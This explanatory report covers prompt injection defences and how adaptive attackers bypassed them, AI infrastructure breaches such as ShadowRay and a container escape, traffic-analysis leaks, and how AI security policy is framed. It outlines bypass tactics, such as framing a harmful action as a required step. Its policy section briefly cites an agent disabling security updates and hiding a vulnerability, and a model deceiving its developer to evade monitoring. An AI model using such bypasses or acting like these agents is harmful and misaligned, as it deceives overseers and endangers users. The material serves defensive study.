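In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an article by David C, a technical director there. He wrote it because many security specialists assumed that prompt injection was like SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old type of attack on databases.

In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form field meant for something else, such as a name, and the database may run it. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever it contains.

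David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate places for data and instructions. Developers can train models to prefer some instructions, mark untrusted text or filter out suspicious phrases. But these methods try to add a distinction that the models lack, and attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

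Instead, David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker does not have. In EchoLeak, for example, the outsider could not read the company's files but Copilot could. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and to choose a different technology if they cannot accept that risk. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

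The argument is about how current models work, and it does not rule out a model with separate channels for instructions and data. David C says only that there is a good chance the problem will never be fully solved. But companies are deploying current models now, and he fears a repeat of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them.

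### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The best-known attempt to separate instructions from data is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). CaMeL leaves the language model unchanged and puts ordinary software around it.

Suppose a manager at the shop asks an agent to find the latest email from a supplier and send a price list to the address in it. A planning model receives the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the price list and sends it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks that record against the shop's security policies. One policy might forbid sending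 price lists to an address taken from an outside email unless the manager approves.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the customer database, that instruction never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step for it. This is close to what a parameterised query does. It doesn't contradict the NCSC's argument, because the model that reads the email is just as easy to confuse as before. David C himself recommends this approach and cites the CaMeL paper.

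In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *CapLite* (2026) later tested CaMeL with small models. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks (0.14%), but it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. While under attack, it completed about 29% of the tasks, whereas three less strict defences completed 35 to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

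CaMeL's protection also depends heavily on its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful. Both *CapLite* and *The LLMbda Calculus* propose rival designs, so the researchers had a reason to emphasise CaMeL's weaknesses.

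An attacker can also supply false data instead of a hostile instruction. For example, he might format part of an email so that the second model extracts the wrong address. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL and 23.1% with its normal policies. A stricter version, which also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data, stopped all of them. But complete policies are much harder to write for a real company than for a test.

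CaMeL loses some usefulness because the planning model has to write the program before anyone has seen the data, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats specifying these formats as a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools. Planning is harder for an agent that operates a computer through the screen, since the plan has to allow for every screen that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that these long plans accounted for most of the cost of running CaMeL itself. Some requests hardly fit the design, such as when a manager asks an agent to read a document and do whatever it says, because the manager wants the document's contents to determine the agent's actions.

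### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many other defences keep the agent's design and try to make the model or a filter better at resisting hostile text. Researchers have often tested these defences on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because a real attacker can study a defence and adapt the attack to it.

Researchers attacked 12 published defences, mostly with automated methods. Their software wrote hostile texts, scored the results and used the most successful texts to write the next batch. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

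| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
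| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret test of the input | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model does not lose track of it. The attackers got around this by presenting the harmful action as a step the agent had to take before it could complete the request. They got past filters with text that looked like a routine company policy. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block many legitimate documents.

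On a subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates are higher than most real attackers would achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed large amounts of computing power, and they gave the attacking software each filter's confidence score as feedback. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually gets no feedback. The researchers also accept that filters help stop unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences works like CaMeL, which five of the same researchers helped develop.

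A later experiment suggests that training on known attacks gives poor protection partly because the attacks can be too similar. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at three universities used two automated tools to collect attacks on a small model, then retrained the model separately on each collection. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. But new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks.

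They then built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who had about 250 tries at each task still succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks, but the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. An agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks during one attack, because the filter discarded every document it flagged, including information the agent needed.

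### Current success rates

A success rate means little unless it comes with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% chance and 100 attempts:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Extra attempts cost an attacker little. He can send more emails, or leave the text on a page that many agents will read.

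Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply showed no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the researchers regard these rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks.

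Newer models do better on a follow-up test built from 1,130 of the attacks people found in a later round. Anthropic published the results in July 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many models, and none were written specifically for Opus 5.

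Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who adapted their methods. The table gives results for the versions that reason before answering. "Probes" are safeguards that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, and "auto mode" adds a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Model and safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
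|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Opus 4.8, none | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Programming | Opus 5, none | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Programming | Opus 5, probes | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer | Opus 4.8, none | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Using a computer | Opus 5, none | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a computer | Opus 5, probes | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.8, none | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
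| Web browsing | Opus 5, none | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Web browsing | Opus 5, auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the programming test, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts against an unprotected Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker eventually succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. A company that looked only at the success rate per attempt would underestimate its risk from a persistent attacker.

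Treating attempts as independent would overestimate how many scenarios an attacker can break. At a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, 200 independent attempts per scenario would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. In the computer-use test, independent attempts would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios, but the attacker broke one. All of the roughly 15 successful attempts were in that scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. Opus 5 seems to resist attacks reliably in most situations but to have a few weak points that an attacker can exploit repeatedly, a pattern that an average across scenarios doesn't show.

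These results are much better than those from earlier in the year. VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model operated a computer without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

After the browsing result, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which is encouraging, but even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.2%. The attacker also had only ten tries at each scenario, compared with 200 in the other tests. And the result depends on Anthropic's safeguards, which a company that builds its own agent around the model might not have.

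Developers are difficult to compare in this much detail. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave separate rates for each setting, while other developers' cards did not. Gray Swan has continued its competition through August 2026 and has started a three-week bug bounty on complete commercial agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The bounty should better show how well finished products resist attacks.

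### Limiting what an agent can do

A company can reduce the damage from prompt injection without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose attackers send the shop's agent 10,000 hostile emails and 0.2% of them work. If the agent can refund up to $2,000 at a time, the 20 successful emails could cost the shop:

20 × $2,000 = $40,000

If the payment system requires a person's approval for any refund above $50, the same 20 emails cost at most $1,000. This works because ordinary software enforces the limit, and the wording of an email cannot change it.

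This is the principle of least privilege, which DSIT applies to AI systems in general. For language models, David C recommends a version that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a customer's email could then look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. Under this rule EchoLeak would have failed, because Copilot would have lost access to internal files when it read a stranger's email.

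The rule makes agents less useful. Copilot could no longer answer a supplier's question from an internal document, though an employee could reasonably want it to. The agent could draft a reply from the supplier's email alone and an employee could add the internal information, but this saves the employee less work.

Least privilege also cannot prevent an attacker from misusing permissions that the agent needs. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios, a hostile email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An agent that sorts email has to be able to do both. Similarly, an agent with permission to send email can put confidential data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Preventing that requires a check on what the agent sends and to whom.

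Human approval helps only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. A hijacked agent may describe its actions falsely, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the full logs too long for people to inspect effectively. The payment or email system should therefore display the real amount or recipient without relying on the model's summary. Software can check the logs for simpler warning signs, such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. David C expects most attackers to need several tries, so a company that watches for these failures may catch an attack before it succeeds.

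## Attacks on the servers and data centres that run AI

An attacker who cannot fool a model may still be able to take over the software and machines that run it. When a customer asks the online shop's assistant about an order, the question passes through several layers before any chip starts computing a reply.

The shop's program sends the question with an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account so the model's supplier can bill the shop. If the assistant is an agent, an agent framework carries out the model's commands, and connectors link it to tools such as the order database. At the supplier, an inference server holds the weights in memory and answers requests from many customers at once. A cluster scheduler assigns each job to a machine. Jobs usually run in containers, which package a program with its files and keep it apart from other programs, although all the containers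 on a machine share one operating system. The calculations run on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs).

| Layer | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|
| Interface and keys | Use of the model at the victim's expense |
| Agent framework and connectors | Stored passwords and keys for the connected tools |
| Inference server | Users' prompts and replies, and the decrypted weights |
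| Cluster scheduler | The ability to run programs on every machine in the cluster |
| Container | One customer's code and data, or the whole machine if the attacker can escape |
| Accelerator | Data left in its memory, or the ability to corrupt calculations |
| Building | Physical access to the machines, and control of their power and cooling |

A stolen key usually harms one account, while control of a scheduler or a host machine can harm every customer whose work runs there.

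Servers can be attacked below the operating system, whether or not they run AI. Many contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to restart and repair the machine remotely. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that an intruder who takes over this controller may be able to plant code in the software that starts the machine. Such code can remain after the operating system is reinstalled and the hard drive is replaced.

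### Ray servers open to the internet

Ray is an open-source framework that divides AI work among many machines. Its Jobs API, an interface for submitting programs, did not require a password because Ray's developers expected companies to keep it on a private network. Anyone who could reach an exposed server could therefore run programs on it. Security specialists list this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute the label and published advice on safe configuration instead of a patch.

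Attackers had begun to exploit the flaw by late 2023. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, which their company, Oligo Security, discovered in early November 2025. It may have started in September 2024. A group calling itself IronErn440 sent exposed servers a job that made them contact an address the group controlled, which showed the group which servers would run its commands. The group then used Ray's own scheduling functions to start malware on every machine in a cluster.

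The malware mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud passwords and opened connections for the attackers, one of which lasted 22 hours. It limited itself to about 60% of the processors and hid its use of GPUs, so Ray's dashboard reported that they were idle. The attackers particularly wanted clusters with NVIDIA's A100 chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. At $3.50 an hour, a cluster of 100 would cost its owner:

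100 × $3.50 × 24 = $8,400 a day

GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the group's account on 5 November. Five days later the group was distributing its malware from GitHub.

Oligo found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when it first reported on the attacks in March 2024. It confirmed that only some of these servers were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Leftover comments in the malware suggest that a language model wrote parts of it, so the campaign was probably also an example of cyber risk from AI.

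### An escape from NVIDIA's containers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to NVIDIA's chips. Each time a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host machine with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this program accepted settings that came with the container. A hostile customer could use a three-line file to define a container with a setting that made the helper load code from inside the container. That code would then run on the host with administrator rights.

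CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, affected every version up to 1.17.7. If several customers shared a machine, an attacker could use the flaw to read or change all their data and models. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported it at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025), listed data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service among the possible results, so the flaw threatened integrity, confidentiality and availability.

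Wiz called the flaw a systemic risk because all the major cloud providers use the toolkit. However, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the public record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment from 18 July 2025 that found no known exploitation. That was only three days after the fix, so it is little evidence about whether attackers used the flaw later. Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit a year earlier, which suggests that companies should expect more.

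### Langflow, exploited within a day

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-33017, allowed anyone who could reach a Langflow server to run code on it without logging in. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that the security advisory appeared on 17 March 2026, attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later, and scripts that exploited the flaw followed within another hour.

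The timings come from Sysdig, a security company that watched the attacks on its own decoy servers. In the first 48 hours it recorded attempts from six internet addresses. Four of these sent identical code within minutes of one another and probably belonged to one operator. The decoy data is good evidence of how fast attackers moved, but not of how many real companies they broke into.

CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix it, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). An agency that met the deadline could still have been exposed for three weeks after the advisory.

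### Stolen API keys

An attacker with a valid API key can use a hosted AI model without exploiting a software flaw. In May 2024, Sysdig described intruders who had used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude, and named the practice "LLMjacking". It estimated that, in the worst case, an intruder who used the models up to the account's limits could run up charges of more than $46,000 a day.

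Some thieves resell the access they steal. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it later called Storm-2139. It alleged that the group had collected Microsoft customers' credentials from public sources, used them to reach Microsoft's AI services, and sold access along with instructions for producing sexual images of celebrities. The buyers' requests would have appeared to come from the customers whose credentials were used. The alleged scheme was both a security incident for those customers and a misuse of AI that harmed the people in the images.

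### Shared chips and shared memory

These four cases involve AI software, but an unprotected control panel, a container escape, a code injection flaw and a stolen password are familiar problems. They recur in AI partly because companies put new software on the internet before anyone has secured it. Other risks come from the way AI hardware works.

Accelerators are expensive, so operators share them among customers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an operator does not clear a chip's memory properly after one job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. They also cite research on Rowhammer attacks against GPUs, in which a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that the values in neighbouring cells change. If those neighbouring cells hold a model's weights, the model can become much less accurate, even though the original file is unchanged.

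Inference servers can also reuse cached calculations when a prompt begins with the same words as a recent one, so the reply starts sooner. An attacker who shares the server can guess the beginning of another customer's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that the guess is right. The attacker can also send several guesses together and see which answer comes back first.

*Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence that delays replies until they take about as long as they would without the cache. The defence also holds back groups of suspicious replies so that their order reveals nothing. It does both only when the pattern of requests looks like an attack, so ordinary users keep the benefit of the cache. A simpler defence is to give each customer a separate cache, but this loses the savings from sharing.

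Large training clusters are also designed to put speed ahead of isolation. The accelerators have to exchange results constantly, so operators use networks that let one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. This avoids delay, but it also bypasses a place where security software would normally check the traffic.

Hardware in these clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and a single failure can halt a training run that takes weeks. Defective chips can also return wrong answers without reporting an error. An investigator who finds corrupted results therefore has to consider a hardware fault as well as an attack, the same difficulty that arose earlier with the intent test.

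### What encrypted conversations reveal

Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The service encrypts every piece, but each encrypted piece is a fixed number of bytes longer than the original. If that number is 60, a packet containing "laundering" takes up 70 bytes and one containing "is" 62. An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network cannot read the words, but can record the sizes of the packets and the gaps between them.

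In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this record reveals what a conversation is about. The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version to 28 commercial models up to 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of training.

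Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models, according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84%, and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71%.

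Nearly half the recorded conversations were about money laundering, which makes the test much easier than real surveillance. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker would catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms.

That projection is fragile. For four of the 17 models, precision fell to 10.5% when the attacker tried to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce this figure. It would mean about 4.3 false alarms in every 10,000 conversations, compared with half a correct one:

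0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

The "100%" figure probably means that no false alarm occurred in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to establish how often one would occur among millions of conversations. Microsoft's public account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the precision figures are projections. The attack is still a practical concern, especially because an observer could watch the same person over many conversations and become more certain.

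The researchers tested three fixes. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, which responded less well to them than most models did.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text of varying length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

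By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. Microsoft considers that its own version, random padding, reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. A score of 92.9% can still mean substantial protection when the topic is rare. One unprotected model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% when the attacker tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations, which means more than 40 false alarms for each correct result. But a better classifier or more training data could improve the attacker's results, and McDonald and Bar Or found that accuracy was still rising as they collected more data.

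A later study suggests that traffic reveals more than a single topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models. Using packet sizes and timing, their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time (guessing would give 10%). It also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as programming or summarising, 76.7% of the time (guessing would give 17%). In a separate test, it identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing up to 90.7% of the time.

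These tests were also easier than real surveillance. The classifier only had to choose from a list of known answers, there were just 60 different prompts, and the researchers ran the models on their own server, so the results do not show how well commercial services' protections work.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The AI Action Plan, a US government policy document, called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's first step was SP 800-239, a draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson that compares these centres with scientific supercomputers. NIST already had security guidance for supercomputers and wanted to know how much of it would apply to AI data centres. The draft divides a data centre into four zones.

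| Zone | What it does | Main differences from a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Checks users and lets requests in | An AI gateway also handles requests from outside applications and filters prompts and replies |
| Computing | Trains and runs models | Many more accelerators, less precise arithmetic and a large collection of AI software |
| Data storage | Keeps datasets and models | Huge stores of raw text, images and video, and more exchange with outside systems |
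| Management | Configures and monitors the other zones | More logging, more checks for unusual behaviour and more legal requirements |

The access zone differs most between supercomputers and AI data centres. A supercomputer typically serves researchers who log in to run calculations, whereas an AI data centre may handle queries from the public all day. Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway a security chokepoint and recommend recording requests and replies there so that staff can detect attacks such as distillation. They also recommend checking every user and program continuously, using confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve each new model before it goes into service.

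The draft describes a "trust dilemma" among three parties. Suppose the shop uses one company's model on another company's servers. The shop, as the tenant, wants its customers' conversations to stay private. The model's owner wants to protect the weights from theft and sabotage. The operator of the servers has to protect them from malicious code a tenant might bring in. Some of the recommended measures conflict. For example, confidential computing is meant to stop the operator from reading a tenant's data, but somebody has to read prompts and replies to detect misuse. The three parties would have to agree on who keeps those records and who may open them.

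The law firm Wiley, in an analysis that Mondaq republished, notes that the draft presents security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the operator's obligations. That emphasis is reasonable for hardware, which tenants cannot inspect, but less helpful for a stolen API key or an exposed Ray server, where the tenant often made the mistake.

NIST published the initial draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is voluntary for private companies, though Wiley expects that a final version could be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. The draft lays groundwork and contains few requirements that an inspector could test. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to a related project. It is therefore not a complete security plan for a data centre, because an attacker can also stop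 the service by shutting down the cooling.

Companies that want to follow a security standard currently have to adapt a general one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind widely used standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, do not hold for AI. The practices behind these standards are still useful, as the cases in this section show.

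### How much ordinary security would have prevented

| Case | Ordinary measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | Keep the servers off the public internet | Would have stopped nearly all of the attacks |
| NVIDIA toolkit | Separate customers with virtual machines | Would have contained an escape even before the fix |
| Langflow | Require a private network connection to reach the server | Would have stopped strangers from using the flaw |
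| Stolen keys | Keep keys out of public code and cap spending | Would have prevented many thefts and limited the cost of others |
| Cache timing | Give each customer a separate cache | Stops the attack between customers but slows the service |
| Whisper Leak | Encrypt the traffic | Did not help, because the attack works on encrypted traffic |

Ray is the clearest case, since a firewall rule would have protected most victims. The remaining danger would have come from an insider or an intruder already on the company's network.

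Patching alone would have given limited protection. There was no patch for the Ray flaw, and customers who shared a machine were exposed to the NVIDIA flaw until July 2025 even if they kept their software up to date. Companies would have had to install the Langflow fix in less than a day, which few can do reliably. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, because containers alone are not dependable enough. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it still has another barrier to cross.

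Wiz also argues that old-fashioned infrastructure flaws are the most immediate threat to AI, ahead of AI-specific attacks. The company sells cloud security, and it made the claim in July 2025, before much of the evidence that attackers use prompt injection appeared. But the claim fits the Ray and Langflow attacks and part of the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents should not have been able to reach the internet.

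The shop can protect itself against most of the cases in the table without AI expertise. It can store its API key in a password vault, set a daily spending limit, and put its agent software behind a login. Whisper Leak is different because the supplier controls how it sends replies. The shop can choose a supplier that pads its packets, or turn off streaming for sensitive conversations, so that the customer waits a few seconds and receives the whole answer at once.

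## Why policy merges the three kinds of risk

Some official documents on AI cover only attacks on AI systems, while others group attacks, malfunctions and misuse together. What a company achieves by complying depends on which risks the document covers. The online shop could meet every requirement of a security code and still have an assistant that gives customers wrong answers.

### Documents that keep the risks apart

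The UK's voluntary code of practice is the clearest attempt to treat attacks on AI as a separate subject. Its 13 principles run from staff training to the disposal of old models, and ETSI kept them in the standard it adopted in December 2025. When DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025, it said the government would regulate the most powerful models separately, through a law placing binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing them.

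Even so, parts of the code go beyond attacks. Provision 2.2 requires developers and operators to build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and only the first requires an attacker. Principle 4 recommends human oversight and outputs that people can easily assess, which would help the shop catch an agent's mistakes as well as a hijacking. Under provision 12.2, operators should check their logs for changes in behaviour due to data poisoning or data drift. Data drift is a change in a model's inputs over time that makes it less accurate, and it doesn't require an attacker either. DSIT may have included it because an operator who sees strange outputs can't yet tell whether poisoning or drift caused them.

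NIST divides the subject differently in its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its general cyber security framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, set out three areas of work:

- "Secure", which means protecting the components of AI systems;
- "Defend", which means using AI for cyber defence;
- "Thwart", which means resisting cyber attacks that people carry out with AI.

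The first area matches security risk to AI and the third matches cyber risk from AI. Safety risk has no area of its own. That is reasonable in a guide to cyber security, but a company could work through all three areas without addressing hallucinations. NIST released the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In March, the draft was still the only version NIST listed.

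NIST's plans for incident response include all three kinds of risk but sort them into two groups. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating incidents with AI "as the object" from those with AI "as the subject". In the first group, an adversary compromises the AI system, for example by prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. The second group contains both misuse, such as a government using several accounts to run hacking operations through a chatbot, and malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

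This grouping is close to the test of target or source and has the same weakness, because it puts hacking and delusions together even though they need different responses. Some cases could also go in either group. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack, but distillation as misuse when a hostile group uses it to train an uncensored model. The distillation campaigns described earlier used thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the developers had good reason to treat them as attacks too.

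NIST published the workshop report, IR 8621, in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The guidance on attacks is therefore more certain to appear than the guidance on other harm, though NIST has set no deadline for either. A week after the workshop report, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

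### Laws and guidance that combine them

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act puts safety and security in the same requirement. "High-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article then addresses resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in paragraph 4 and, separately, outsiders who try to change how a system behaves in paragraph 5, which names data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

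These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law took effect in July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It has applied since 2 August 2025 and gives developers four main duties. They must test their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The first three duties mostly concern harm that the model might do to others. The fourth concerns harm to the model, and the article does not define what level of protection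 is "adequate".

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, puts security and safety under a single term. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
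- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first item is a security incident that the law calls a safety incident. The last two mainly cover control incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. The second can include cyber attacks, but the law counts an attack as a catastrophic risk only if the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, and carries out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight". The GTG-1002 campaign had human operators, so it would probably not qualify even if it had caused that much harm.

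Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US went furthest in combining the risks. Their joint guidance on AI agents, published on 1 May 2026, covers threats to these systems "as well as risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). The full text (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026) sorts the security risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

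The agencies define behaviour risks as the ways in which agents "may act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". Their examples include an agent that turns off security updates to avoid restarts after being told to keep a system running as much as possible, and an agent that finds a vulnerability and hides it. Neither example involves an attacker, but the same group also includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, data poisoning and adversarial examples.

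The main example the agencies give for this group shows how loose it is. A company gives an agent wide permissions so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both, although the insider is not on the team allowed to delete logs. This is a fault in access control, because the company did not make the agent check who was asking. The agent did not misread the request or pursue a goal of its own.

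| Document | Attacks on AI | Harm without an attack | AI used to attack others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | Main subject | A few provisions | Almost nothing |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (draft) | "Secure" | Left out | "Thwart" |
| NIST's planned incident guidance | Part A | Possible Part B | Possible Part B |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Paragraph 5 | Paragraph 4 | Left out |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Duty to protect the model | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
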